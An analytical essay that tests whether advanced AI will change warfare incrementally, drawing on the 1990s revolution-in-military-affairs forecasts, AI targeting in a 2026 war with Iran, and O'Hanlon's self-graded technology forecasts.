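# Is Advanced AI Just Another Military Technology? What Past Revolutions in Warfare Can Tell Us

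## What does it mean to call AI just another military technology?

Soldiers and scholars have often disagreed about how much a new technology, such as gunpowder artillery, the railway, the aircraft or the atomic bomb, would change war. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and NATO already use AI software to find targets and plan operations, and companies are building far more capable systems. Some analysts expect AI to change war incrementally because earlier military technologies did, with opponents adapting and political leaders still deciding what the fighting is for. This is the continuity argument. Other analysts expect a discontinuity, a change that past trends and adaptation give no reason to expect. Specialists have not settled the matter. In the October 2026 podcast discussion *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, Horowitz,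 Pettyjohn and colleagues (2026) were still asking whether a revolution in warfare is under way and whether it matters.

### The argument in four steps

The continuity argument usually turns up in pieces. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Past technologies that enthusiasts announced as revolutions changed war less than the enthusiasts promised.
2. The shortfall had general causes: opponents adapt, armed forces change slowly, and politics sets the aims of war.
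3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that matter.
4. So one should expect AI to change war incrementally.

James Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, comes closest to fully stating the view that AI is just another military technology. He builds on the strategist Colin Gray, who in 1996 listed his reservations about the revolution in military affairs (RMA), an idea then fashionable in American defence circles. An RMA is a change in how wars are fought that makes earlier methods obsolete. Enthusiasts thought the 1991 Gulf War had demonstrated one in reconnaissance-strike, which links sensors, communications and precision weapons so that forces can quickly hit what they see. Wirtz writes that thirty years later, what once looked revolutionary looks increasingly mundane.

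Most of the general causes appear in Gray's reservations. Opponents study a successful method, so it may fail tomorrow "precisely because it worked yesterday". Technology spreads, especially when commercial firms develop it, as they did with information technology. A force that relies on better information becomes vulnerable to losing it. Old weapons stay in service, and the new system often ends up supporting them. Gray also complained that the RMA debate neglected the political and social side of war, and he doubted that reconnaissance-strike would matter much in small, deeply political conflicts.

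Armed forces can be very slow to change. Regens, in *Artificial intelligence is transforming the character of war*, repeats a remark by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who thought it hard to teach soldiers a new idea and harder still to rid them of an old one. In *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 survey of seven centuries of warfare published in The National Interest, Andrew Krepinevich counts almost a hundred years between when cannon arrived in numbers on European battlefields and when they transformed sieges.

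Part of the case for calling AI just another military technology is that it developed from earlier ones. Wirtz sees the drones in the Russia-Ukraine war, some of which AI helps to guide, as the next phase of the information-based changes that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s. He expects a later technology to make drones less prominent in turn. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, traces military algorithms back decades before the current boom.

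Two steps in this argument look weak even before they are tested. First, Regens also places AI in a line with tanks, aircraft, radar and carriers, but he thinks those technologies revolutionised warfare, so a reader can accept the resemblance and still expect a great deal of change. Second, Gray's list included warnings that the future is not the present "only more so" and that historical analogies mislead. He aimed them at the enthusiasts of 1996, but they apply equally to anyone who infers from those enthusiasts' disappointment that the next technology will disappoint too. Later sections test the steps against the record, including the forecasts of the 1990s, nuclear weapons and the wars of 2022 to 2026.

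### Four levels at which war can change

To say that a technology "changes war" is to say very little until one adds where. Military writers commonly separate three levels. Paul Lushenko, in The Conversation's *Cult of the drone*, defines them as the tactical (battlefield actions such as raids), the operational (the coordination of such actions towards larger military objectives) and the strategic (the use of those objectives to secure political aims, above all the end of a war). The dispute over AI needs a slightly different division, because it also concerns the tools themselves and the chance that wars begin:

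- what the tool can do, for example how many targets a headquarters can find in a day;
- how battles are fought;
- who wins wars;
- whether states fight at all.

As air power shows, change can be abrupt at one level, such as the tools of war, and slight at another, such as who wins. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, US Air Force generals and senior policymakers hope that AI will overcome air power's historic inability to win wars alone. Bombing had already improved enormously as a tool over the preceding decades, so they are hoping that AI will change who wins.

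The pace of change itself influences whether states go to war. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a commentary on a research paper, compares two cases. If AI brings its benefits gradually, a country that lags in developing it has little reason to attack, since war would be worse than falling somewhat behind. If AI brings an abrupt and decisive advantage, the lagging country must either strike before it is too late or accept permanent inferiority, so it may attack before anyone has the decisive system.

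The American war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how analysts can agree on the facts but judge AI at different levels of war. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, with an AI system used in the targeting. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen see in that system "a revolution in military intelligence and targeting". *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, paraphrases from memory a diplomat who thought that AI had helped with operations but had been no good at strategy, because the United States had underestimated Iran's resilience and overestimated the chances of regime change. The diplomat only presumed that American planners had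 used AI for strategy at all. Even so, the remark doesn't conflict with Mande and Allen's view, which is about the tool rather than the war.

### Three things called AI

The word "AI" covers at least three different things in this debate.

The AI that armed forces know best is software that recognises and ranks targets. The system in the Iran example, Maven Smart System, grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. It puts data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map. The US command for the Middle East had 179 such sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put a box around objects that may be targets, and a person checks the label. The program then proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could make the strike, comparing time, distance and fuel, and the person gives the order. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026)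 records that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, insisted that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

Agents are programs, mostly built on large language models, that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. Mande and Allen note that coding agents, overseen by human engineers, now write most of the software at many technology companies. The line between agents and targeting software is already blurring, since Maven includes tools for building language-model assistants that draw on an organisation's own data.

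Systems better than experts at nearly everything do not exist yet. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University Press, calls such a system superintelligence, which it defines as an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities in every relevant domain. It treats the term as equivalent to artificial general intelligence (AGI), though other writers use AGI for systems at about the human level. Below, "advanced AI" means both agents and these possible later systems, unless the text names only one.

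In 2018 Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the Pentagon wanted "narrow" AI that could put together courses of action, which he distinguished from the Terminators of science fiction (Boyd, 2018, *Pentagon Doesn't Want Real Artificial Intelligence In War, Former Official Says*). In *Humanity's Last Order*, James Lacey (2026) distinguishes agents from AGI. He argues that in a war sped up by agents, people can still set objectives and limits in advance and step in when they must. But if both sides have AGI, he argues, the side that slows down to let a human step in will see its forces shattered.

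This distinction matters for the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies. Evidence that Maven behaves like an improved version of reconnaissance-strike supports that claim for targeting software, but much less for agents and hardly at all for Lacey's AGI. Likewise, a forecast about AGI is not evidence of what a targeting program did in Iran.

### What makes a revolution in military affairs

The idea of a revolution in military affairs (RMA) came from Soviet theorists. In the 1980s they wrote of a "military-technical revolution" because they feared that American reconnaissance-strike systems would cancel the Soviet advantage in numbers in Europe. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank for long-term military competition, took up the idea and changed its emphasis. Technology makes a revolution possible, he wrote, but "the revolution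 itself takes place only when new concepts of operation develop", in many cases along with new military organisations. FitzSimonds and van Tol (1994), two naval officers on Marshall's staff, explain that the name changed because "military-technical revolution" suggested that technology was the main cause.

In an article on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Owen Daniels quotes Marshall's line and breaks an RMA into four elements. Krepinevich had listed the same four in 1994 and held that each is necessary and none is sufficient. The German campaign of 1940 is a standard example. Technological change gave Europe's armies better engines, radios and aircraft. Military systems evolution, the building of new technology into usable equipment, turned the crude tank of the First World War into a sturdy weapon. Krepinevich judges that the British and French armoured forces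 were roughly equal to the German in size and quality. Germany pulled ahead through operational innovation, massing tanks for speed and surprise, and through organisational adaptation, creating panzer divisions that freed tanks from the pace of soldiers on foot. France surrendered six weeks after the attack began.

The definition of a revolution in military affairs (RMA) does not depend on speed. FitzSimonds and van Tol measure an RMA by the size of the gain over earlier capabilities. Krepinevich calls both the shift from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships and the nuclear shift revolutions, though he estimates that the first took roughly half a century and the second about fifteen years. But *Signs of a Revolution*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called "revolution" an awkward term for a trend that might take fifty years, and the historian Christopher Lawrence says in *Some Thoughts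 on Military Revolutions* (2025) that he has always believed in an "evolution in military affairs" instead. In a May 1994 memo, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall described the coming RMA as "a hypothesis or conjecture", though a plausible one.

A change can be slow and still amount to a revolution in military affairs (RMA), so evidence that armies are absorbing AI slowly does not by itself show that AI will matter little. The concept also sets a high bar for those who expect AI to transform war. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that drones had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine but concluded that they did not amount to an RMA. In *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels applies the four elements of an RMA to American and Chinese forces. In the near term, he expects AI to help complete the reconnaissance-strike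 revolution rather than start one of its own.

### The nature of war and its character

The claim that politics sets the aims of war draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* in the early nineteenth century. His modern readers distinguish the nature of war from its character. Its nature is what all wars share: one side uses force to make the other do its will, for a political purpose, amid fear and uncertainty. Its character is how people fight in a given period, which changes with weapons and terrain. Clausewitz's own wording is less tidy. The foreword to a pair of lectures by the military historians Howard and Guilmartin quotes him as calling the nature of war "complex and changeable".

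Gray thought the RMA might change war's character but could not change its nature. Mark Milley, formerly the most senior US military officer, and Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, take the same view of AI. They write that it is rapidly changing the character of war, but that it is an illusion to think technology will change the human nature of conflict. This view supports the continuity argument less than it seems to, because war's nature could stay the same despite very large changes in how battles go and even in who wins.

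James Mattis, a retired Marine general, held for most of his career that war's nature does not change. On 17 February 2018, when he was US defence secretary, reporters asked him what intelligent machines would do to war. He replied that he was "certainly questioning my original premise" but did not yet have the answers. *AI makes Mattis question fundamental beliefs about war* (Mehta, 2018) reports his reasoning that if war ever ran entirely on automatic pilot, with people as spectators, it would no longer serve a political purpose. This possibility goes well beyond targeting software, but if it came about, it would remove the political limit on which the continuity argument relies.

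M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, argues in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (*Military Strategy Magazine*, 3 December 2026) that earlier technologies changed the means available for strategic purposes, whereas AI acts directly on the thinking by which people make strategy. It can influence how they interpret their purposes, which assumptions they question and which options they consider. Smith defines strategy as the purposeful calculation of how means relate to ends, in pursuit of political objectives and under uncertainty, and he deliberately doesn't require that a human do the calculating. In his account, analysis that once took expert staffs a long time is becoming easy to produce and plentiful, which makes judgement more important. He also asks whether judgement can remain exclusively human.

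Others have reached similar conclusions. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that AI reshapes a commander's judgement, although official doctrine treats it as a neutral aid. They fear that officers will defer to the machine and lose the intuition that only practice builds. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, describes the change in terms of agency and argues that it is more than a technological evolution.

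Smith disputes the premise that AI resembles earlier technologies in the respects that matter. He also casts doubt on the premise that politics sets the aims, since leaders may now form their aims with a machine's help. But he says that AI differs in the *extent* to which it affects strategic thought, so a defender of continuity can reply that earlier inventions had some effect on it too. In Krepinevich's account, for example, the telegraph let American political leaders and their commanders exchange information rapidly during the Civil War. Smith's claim does not depend on AGI, however. He means systems that can already draw inferences and generate options, regardless of what they understand. Some 550 people used one such system, Maven, in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre.

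## Did the revolution in military affairs forecast in the 1990s arrive?

The American revolution in military affairs (RMA) of the 1990s is a good test of the claim that announced revolutions fall short, because officials wrote down what they expected and often gave a date. The United States acquired the precision weapons they described, but it did not get the short, decisive wars that many of them expected to follow. Its rivals acquired similar weapons later than most forecasters had assumed.

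### A Soviet worry becomes an American forecast

Soviet theorists drew much of their evidence for a "military-technical revolution" from Assault Breaker, a project begun in 1978 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and aimed at stopping a Soviet tank offensive well behind the front. An airborne radar would pick out moving armour, and missiles carrying guided bomblets would hit it within minutes. By December 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that this was feasible. Soviet writers called such a system a "reconnaissance-strike complex". *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) reports that they expected it to reach ten times deeper than armies had in the Second World War, with each shot having a 60 to 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, predicted that such weapons would increase conventional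 destructive power at least tenfold.

In Washington, Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment had been reading this literature since the 1970s. Marshall recalled in 2002 that the office first saw the Soviets' anxiety as useful, since more American spending on reconnaissance-strike would intensify it. In December 1990 he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer who had recently joined the office, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right.

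Within weeks of the Gulf War, many observers thought the revolution had arrived. F-117 stealth aircraft had flown 2 per cent of the sorties and struck 40 per cent of the strategic targets. American analysts later calculated that a ton of guided munitions typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. Specialists still dispute why Iraq lost so badly. Krepinevich was more cautious than most at the time. *The Military-Technical Revolution*, his assessment, which the office circulated in July 1992 and his think tank published in 2002, compares the war to Cambrai, the 1917 battle in which Britain first used tanks on a large scale. He thought the change might continue for another one or two decades. American forces had needed nearly six months to link their systems together, and Iraq had neglected simple countermeasures. Krepinevich expected later opponents to use decoys, tunnels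 and constant movement, and some to seek nuclear weapons.

### What officials expected, and by when

In August 1993 Marshall speculated that long-range precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach". Many Americans assumed that other major powers would have it fairly soon, and war games in the 1990s commonly gave it to both sides. His office's July 1993 update also described a different kind of opponent, a "street fighter state" that could not match American technology but would accept heavy losses, fight in difficult terrain and attack civilians. Watts, a retired Air Force officer who had served in Marshall's office, calls that description prescient, but says most of the Pentagon's analysis and war games continued to focus on a rival armed like the United States.

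Official forecasts were soon bolder than Marshall's speculation. In Joint Vision 2010, published in 1996, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that by 2010 better information would let American forces achieve the effects of massed troops without massing them. The Air Force claimed in 1997 that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be able to find, track and target "anything of consequence" on the earth's surface in near real time.

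In December 1997 the National Defense Panel published *Transforming Defense*, a review that Congress had required. The panel's nine members, including Krepinevich, looked ahead to 2010–2020 and wrote that the United States was "on the cusp of a military revolution". Forces that exploited it could dissipate the "fog of war", the uncertainty that commanders have always faced. The panel wanted a tank of 30 to 35 tons, about half the weight of the M1A1 then in service, that would rely on speed, agility and a faster gun. It questioned further upgrades to the M1A1. It also thought Cold War plans for mobilising industry were inappropriate to "the relatively short wars we expect in the future". But it foresaw a contest between "finders" and "hiders", and warned that information superiority would not come easily.

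Other forecasters left out the warning. In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out network-centric warfare, the idea that a force gains more from linking its sensors, commanders and weapons than from improving each ship or aircraft. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, the Marine colonel T. X. Hammes sums up their prediction that the owner of such networks would totally dominate the battlefield and enemies would have to submit. Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued in his 2000 book *Lifting the Fog of War* that American commanders could soon see a battlefield 200 miles on a side, day and night. In Joint Vision 2020, also from 2000, the Pentagon promised "full spectrum dominance" and suggested that an enemy might "surrender after minimal resistance".

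The term RMA was used for at least two forecasts. Krepinevich and Marshall expected a long competition in which several powers would eventually have reconnaissance-strike systems. Cebrowski, Garstka and the Joint Vision planners expected the United States to win quickly and nearly every time.

### From faster computers to faster everything

Most of these forecasts were based on progress in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. At the slower rate, the number grows about thirtyfold in a decade. The National Defense Panel reasoned that information technology was transforming businesses and would probably transform armed forces as much. Hammes criticized Cebrowski and Garstka for similarly using studies of companies to support a claim about war.

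Network enthusiasts also drew on Metcalfe's law, which an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, calls the fundamental principle beneath network-centric warfare. The law holds that a network's value rises roughly with the square of the number of users, because each new user can connect to all the others. Ten radios have 45 possible links between them, and a hundred have 4,950. But the number of links grows even if no one on the network has any information about the enemy.

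In the late 1990s, Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, disputed the inference from faster computers to a revolution in warfare in *Beware the "RMA'nia!"*. He agreed that computers and communications were improving fast. But an army also depends on sensors, engines, rocket fuel, armour, mine detectors and missile defences, and he found that these were improving much more slowly. Faster computers could not compensate for a sensor blocked by fog, dust or a crowd. O'Hanlon quoted the Marine general Paul Van Riper as saying, "We had information dominance in Somalia." Yet when American troops fought Somali militias in Mogadishu in the early 1990s, they spotted and destroyed only about 2 of the 60 mortars that fired on them.

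O'Hanlon was less reliable on the economy. He doubted that computers were adding much to growth, just as American productivity growth was speeding up. His argument about war did not depend on that claim, since even large gains in office productivity would not have made armour lighter.

Forecasters still reasoned from Moore's law after the 1990s, and their conclusions could count against American weapons as well as for them. *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), written for the Pentagon by CSBA, the think tank that Krepinevich led, applies Moore's law to stealth. It argues that if computing power kept doubling every two years or so, radars would eventually pick out even stealthy aircraft, and air-defence missiles "will almost always win". CSBA conceded that only classified data could settle the matter, and noted that the Pentagon still planned to buy 2,443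 F-35 stealth fighters. In June 2025 American B-2 stealth bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites and came home undamaged, but the raid was a weak test of the forecast because Israel had already wrecked much of Iran's air defence.

### Afghanistan and Iraq

Precision weapons arrived roughly when forecast. Guided weapons made up 7 or 8 per cent of the munitions American aircraft used against Iraq in 1991, about 30 per cent over Yugoslavia in 1999, roughly 60 per cent in Afghanistan in 2001 and between 60 and 70 per cent in Iraq in 2003. Krepinevich and Watts give slightly different figures. The total number of munitions fell from more than 230,000 in the 1991 air campaign to fewer than 28,000 in that of 2003. In 1991 staffs needed several days to draw up the list of targets, which then had to be flown to the aircraft carriers because the services' communications did not work together. By 2003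 the time between finding a target and attacking it had fallen to hours, and sometimes minutes.

In the autumn of 2001, small teams of special forces in Afghanistan picked out Taliban positions, and aircraft destroyed them with guided bombs. Kabul fell five weeks after the bombing began. Krepinevich was impressed, but he noted in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that in 1972 a few American advisers had used air power to stop an offensive by the North Vietnamese army, a far more formidable opponent than the Taliban. The Afghan campaign also showed how quickly a precision force could use up its munitions. By the ninth week the United States had used about half of its roughly 10,000 kits for turning ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones. The Pentagon raised production from 750 kits a month to 2,000, and then opened a second line to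 reach 5,000.

Baghdad fell in April 2003, three weeks after the start of an invasion that its commander, General Tommy Franks, had announced as "a campaign unlike any other in history". Krepinevich judged it "probably premature" to conclude that the revolution had arrived, since the United States had so far only become much better at the existing kind of warfare. He thought that the Iraqi army, with its old tanks and no air support, would have looked familiar to the Germans of 1940.

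After the insurgencies began, American troops stayed in Iraq until the end of 2011 and in Afghanistan until 2021, when the Taliban retook Kabul. The panel had forecast short wars. In The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, the historian and retired Army officer Andrew Bacevich calls the document a hoax that the Pentagon played on itself. He accepts that Franks described the march to Baghdad accurately enough, but argues that the planners mistakenly left out history, politics and culture, so technologically inferior enemies could draw American forces into wars of attrition and deny them their political aims. Bacevich also grants that the armed forces had not fully put Joint Vision 2020 into practice when the wars began, so the wars were an imperfect test of a networked force. But it is hard to see how a better network would have helped a commander learn which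 Iraqi government people would accept.

Cebrowski saw success in the same wars. By 2005 he was running the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, and in its publication *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* he called recent progress "most encouraging" and evident in both Afghanistan and Iraq. He was talking about networks, which had improved, while Bacevich was asking whether the United States had achieved its aims.

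American forces did adapt within these wars. In 1991 their aircraft had almost no success against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, even when a launcher had just revealed its position by firing. A decade or more later, special operations units had built a system for finding and striking individual al-Qaeda and Taliban commanders in real time, with drone crews in Nevada launching the weapons. In *Anticipating Contemporary War* (2011), the strategist Antulio Echevarria recalls the historian Michael Howard's 1974 remark that armed forces always get their doctrine wrong, and that what matters is "their capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives". The units that hunted commanders met that standard in battle, but the Taliban replaced its dead commanders and won the war.

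### Future Combat Systems

The Army bet more on the information revolution than any other service. Its leaders wanted a force light enough to fly to a distant war at short notice. They expected a network to make up for thinner armour, because crews who knew where the enemy was could shoot first or keep away. The Future Combat Systems programme was meant to build that force from a family of new vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and missile launchers.

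In Iraq the main threat to a vehicle was often a bomb buried in the road, which the network could not detect. The Army had to rush heavily armoured trucks to its soldiers while it was still designing light vehicles. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, cancelled the $87 billion vehicle project, saying the design did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. By then the Army had spent about $18 billion on the whole programme. Computing had advanced about as fast as the planners had hoped, but armour had not. The Army still uses the Abrams tank, whose upgrades the panel had questioned in 1997, and the current version is heavier than the one the panel wanted to replace.

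In one case, by contrast, the services rejected a technology that engineers had apparently made work. The Air Force and DARPA had developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon designed to search an area with a laser sensor, recognise a target such as a missile launcher and attack it unaided. According to CSBA's 2010 report, it apparently worked by about 2005. Senior airmen were uneasy about autonomous robots on the battlefield, and the Air Force dropped the weapon. The Army kept a version in its Future Combat Systems missile programme, which it ended in April 2010.

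The reorganisation that Marshall and Krepinevich thought essential did not last either. In *Joint Concept Development and Experimentation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Krepinevich (2011) recalled proposing a Joint Forces Command with the main responsibility for transforming the American military. The Pentagon created the command in 1999. Krepinevich was testifying because the Pentagon had decided to close it.

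### Rivals caught up late

Forecasters expected the American lead in long-range precision strike to be brief, but in 2013 Watts could still describe the capability as a virtual American monopoly. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in four years, and in *Precision Strike*, published in The National Interest, Watts asked why precision strike had spread so much more slowly.

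Part of Watts's answer is that other countries needed it less. The United States fights far from home and spent the 2000s hunting people who moved constantly. Russia had neither the money nor a pressing reason to invest, while Britain and France had the skill but would not pay. Watts also argues that the network is the hard part. He calls a strike long-range if it needs a network that can find a target and hit it almost at once, whatever the distance. By this definition, a drone attack on a Taliban leader in Pakistan, flown from Nevada, was long-range, but the F-117 strike on a Baghdad telephone exchange in 1991 was short-range because planners already knew the address.

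Weapons that need no such network spread more easily. Watts described a kit, priced at under $3,000, that screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell. At 30 kilometres, half of unguided shells land within 260 metres of the target, and the kit cuts that distance to 30 metres. He listed ten countries already making guided rockets, shells, mortar rounds or short-range missiles, many of them willing to sell. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, fired about 4,000 rockets at Israel in 2006, nearly all unguided, and CSBA expected its next arsenal to be more accurate. Mahnken (2011), in *Weapons*, also reported that precision weapons were reaching other states and non-state groups after two decades of American advantage.

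Russia fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria from ships in the Caspian Sea in October 2015, and in January 2020 Iranian ballistic missiles hit individual buildings at an Iraqi air base that housed American troops. Both attacks were on fixed targets, so by Watts's definition they did not break the monopoly. The war in Ukraine broke it, as both armies learned after 2022 to find vehicles and guns and hit them within minutes. That was thirty years after Krepinevich's assessment and ten years beyond his upper estimate.

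### Where each forecast held and where it failed

| Forecast | Did the technology exist? | Did forces field it? | Did battles change? | Did it win wars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weapons replace unguided ones | Yes, from the Vietnam War on | Yes, in the United States by 2003 | Yes, against weak conventional armies | It helped topple two governments; the wars went on |
| Commanders see nearly everything that matters | For tanks and ships in the open; poorly for people in crowds, forests and cities | In part, with drones and satellites | Yes, in the hunt for individual commanders | No |
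| A networked force leaves its enemies no choice but to submit | Yes, though building the networks proved hard | Largely | Strikes came much faster | No |
| Light networked vehicles replace heavy tanks | The network in part; the light protection, no | No, cancelled in 2009 | No | Never tried |
| Rivals soon match American reconnaissance-strike | Yes | Late: widely only in the 2020s | Yes, in Ukraine | It has given neither side in Ukraine a quick victory |

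The forecasters were most accurate about equipment that the United States was already buying and least accurate where the outcome depended on an enemy's choices, which they could not have predicted with any amount of computing power. The forecast about light armour was the only one that failed because of engineering.

Joint Vision 2020 also expressed hope that enemies might give up early or not fight at all. Iraq fought anyway in 2003, though badly, against the most capable air force in the world. CSBA suggested that American precision weapons might instead have given Iran a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, to avoid Saddam Hussein's fate.

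### The defenders' reply

Believers in the RMA answer that it had not yet been tested. They were forecasting wars in which both sides had reconnaissance-strike systems, and neither the Taliban nor the Iraqi army had them. CSBA's 2010 report compares the American campaigns to Germany's defeat of Poland in 1939, an easy victory over an opponent without comparable forces. It concludes that for American forces, guided weapons had been "less about new ways of fighting" than about doing familiar things more efficiently. On this view, a revolution matures when the other side has it too, as happened after Germany's early victories. Watts notes that Soviet armoured forces fought the Germans to a standstill in 1943, and that by 1944 the US Army had proportionally more motorised forces working with aircraft than the Germans did.

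The defenders admit that they got the timing wrong. In a press release for Watts's 2011 report, *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, CSBA (2011) acknowledged that the two-sided contest people had envisioned in the 1990s "has not unfolded as most observers expected". But the defenders can attribute the delay to the difficulty of the networks and the lack of need, and neither reason implies that the change would never come.

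The forecasters can also point out that they never promised an American triumph. O'Hanlon, a critic, noted that worry drove Krepinevich as much as enthusiasm did. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, Van Riper commanded a force modelled on what Iran might have by 2007 and opened with a surprise attack that sank sixteen American ships. In a 2010 report, CSBA predicted that war would change more by 2050 than it had since the early 1990s, largely to America's disadvantage. It expected that satellites and computer networks would become targets, that aircraft carriers might no longer survive near a hostile coast, and that ports, bases and massed troops would be exposed to accurate fire. Sending an army overseas in the traditional way might become too costly to sustain.

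This defence works quite well for Krepinevich's 1992 assessment. It does not help Cebrowski and Garstka or Joint Vision 2020, because a network that both sides have cannot give either of them total dominance. It also depends on allowing the forecast a long time to come true. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the mid-1990s the Office of Net Assessment was using a horizon of twenty to fifty years, so a revolution any time between about 2015 and 2045 would fit its forecast. Krepinevich's forecast of "one or two decades" was riskier because it covered a shorter period, and it turned out to be wrong.

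Sceptics doubt that anything revolutionary happened. In *Nothing New*, published in The National Interest, Adam Wunische counts five military revolutions since the 1300s and attributes only the nuclear one to new weapons alone. Submarines led to depth charges and aircraft led to radar, and armies fold each new tool into combined arms, the practice of using different kinds of forces to cover one another's weaknesses. He writes that a general of 1918 would have recognised the operations of the Gulf Wars. Wunische was writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when no two forces with reconnaissance-strike systems had yet fought a war against each other.

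Watts and Wunische both expect countermeasures, but they disagree about whether the contest between finding forces and hiding them is a new kind of war. In practice, that depends on whether an army can still gather tanks, troops and supplies within reach of the enemy's sensors. If it cannot, the methods Germany used in 1940 are obsolete and the RMA has arrived by its own definition, though only in how armies fight battles. Even then, neither side would have the advantage American planners were counting on, because both would be hiding from the same kind of weapon.

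## How accurate were the military technology forecasts that have been scored?

Scoring every forecast on a list made in advance is a fairer test than picking out the forecasts that suit an argument about the RMA. Few people have done this for technology of any kind, and almost nobody has for forecasts more than twenty years ahead. Two American studies from 2018 scored forecasts that military writers made between 1991 and 2000, nearly all of them for 2020. Both studies scored forecasts about military technology, but not about who would win with it.

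### O'Hanlon grades his own forecast

In a book published in 2000, the Brookings analyst Michael O'Hanlon forecast how far 29 areas of military technology would advance by 2020. He doubted that faster computers would revolutionise warfare, and he wanted to check claims by enthusiasts, including the National Defense Panel, that fields such as rocketry and ground vehicles were starting to advance about as fast as computers. He graded his own forecasts eighteen years later in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*.

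He used three grades. "Moderate" progress means performance, such as speed, range or lethality, improves by a few per cent, or at most about 20 per cent. "High" progress means doing existing battlefield tasks far better, perhaps by 50 to 100 per cent. "Revolutionary" progress means doing important battlefield tasks that nobody could attempt before. He admits the terms are subjective.

He began with physics, to see what was possible. Hardly any electromagnetic radiation travels more than 100 to 200 metres through water, for example, which counted against some enthusiasts' expectation that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. He then read the engineering literature on each area and took his estimates to experts, including some at the main American weapons laboratories. A horizon of twenty years suited this method because many weapons take that long to develop. The F-35 fighter and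 the Gerald Ford class of aircraft carriers were already in research or development in 2000.

He forecast revolutionary progress in only two areas, computer hardware and computer software. He expected high progress in eight: robotics, detectors for chemical agents and for germs, communications by radio and by laser, and three kinds of weapon (biological, nonlethal and radio-frequency). For the other 19, including armour, ships, fuels, jet engines and sonar, he expected moderate progress. This is how his forecasts compare with the grades he gave in 2018:

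| Forecast in 2000 | Moderate by 2018 | High by 2018 | Revolutionary by 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary (2 areas) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| High (8 areas) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate (19 areas) | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| All 29 areas | 24 | 2 | 3 |

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus. His forecasts held in 19 of the 29 areas, or 66 per cent, but none of his eight forecasts of "high" progress did. Seven of those areas progressed more slowly than he had expected. Germ detectors, for example, were still slow and worked only at close range, and a prototype at the Department of Homeland Security needed up to 15 minutes to identify a fairly narrow set of pathogens. The eighth area, robotics, exceeded his forecast and became revolutionary. Progress in radar and missiles was also faster than he had expected, high rather than moderate.

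The grades are rather loose. Infrared detectors had become up to a hundred times more sensitive in twenty years, measured by the number of pixels in each array, yet he kept their area's rating at moderate and conceded that this was debatable. He also graded his own forecasts two years before the period they covered had ended. An outside grader might well have raised the ratings of a few more areas.

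### The forecaster who always says "moderate"

A forecaster who predicted "moderate" change in all 29 areas in 2000 would have been right about 24 of them, or 83 per cent, by O'Hanlon's own 2018 grades, easily beating his forecasts. But that forecaster would have missed all five areas that changed most: computer hardware, computer software, robotics, radar and missiles.

Whether O'Hanlon or the rival forecast better depends on how heavily large errors are penalized. O'Hanlon made ten errors of one grade each. The rival made two errors of one grade and three of two grades, for a total of eight grades, so the rival wins on a simple sum. But under the common practice of squaring errors, an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one, so O'Hanlon scores 10, the rival scores 14, and O'Hanlon wins. A defence planner has good reason to penalize large errors heavily, because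 spending too much on chemical detectors wastes some money, whereas an army that has not prepared for drones may lose its vehicles.

When large changes are rare, a forecaster can get a high hit rate by never predicting one. Most announced revolutions in military technology fall short, but knowing this helps a planner very little in judging the next announcement. The planner needs a way to tell the few exceptions from the rest.

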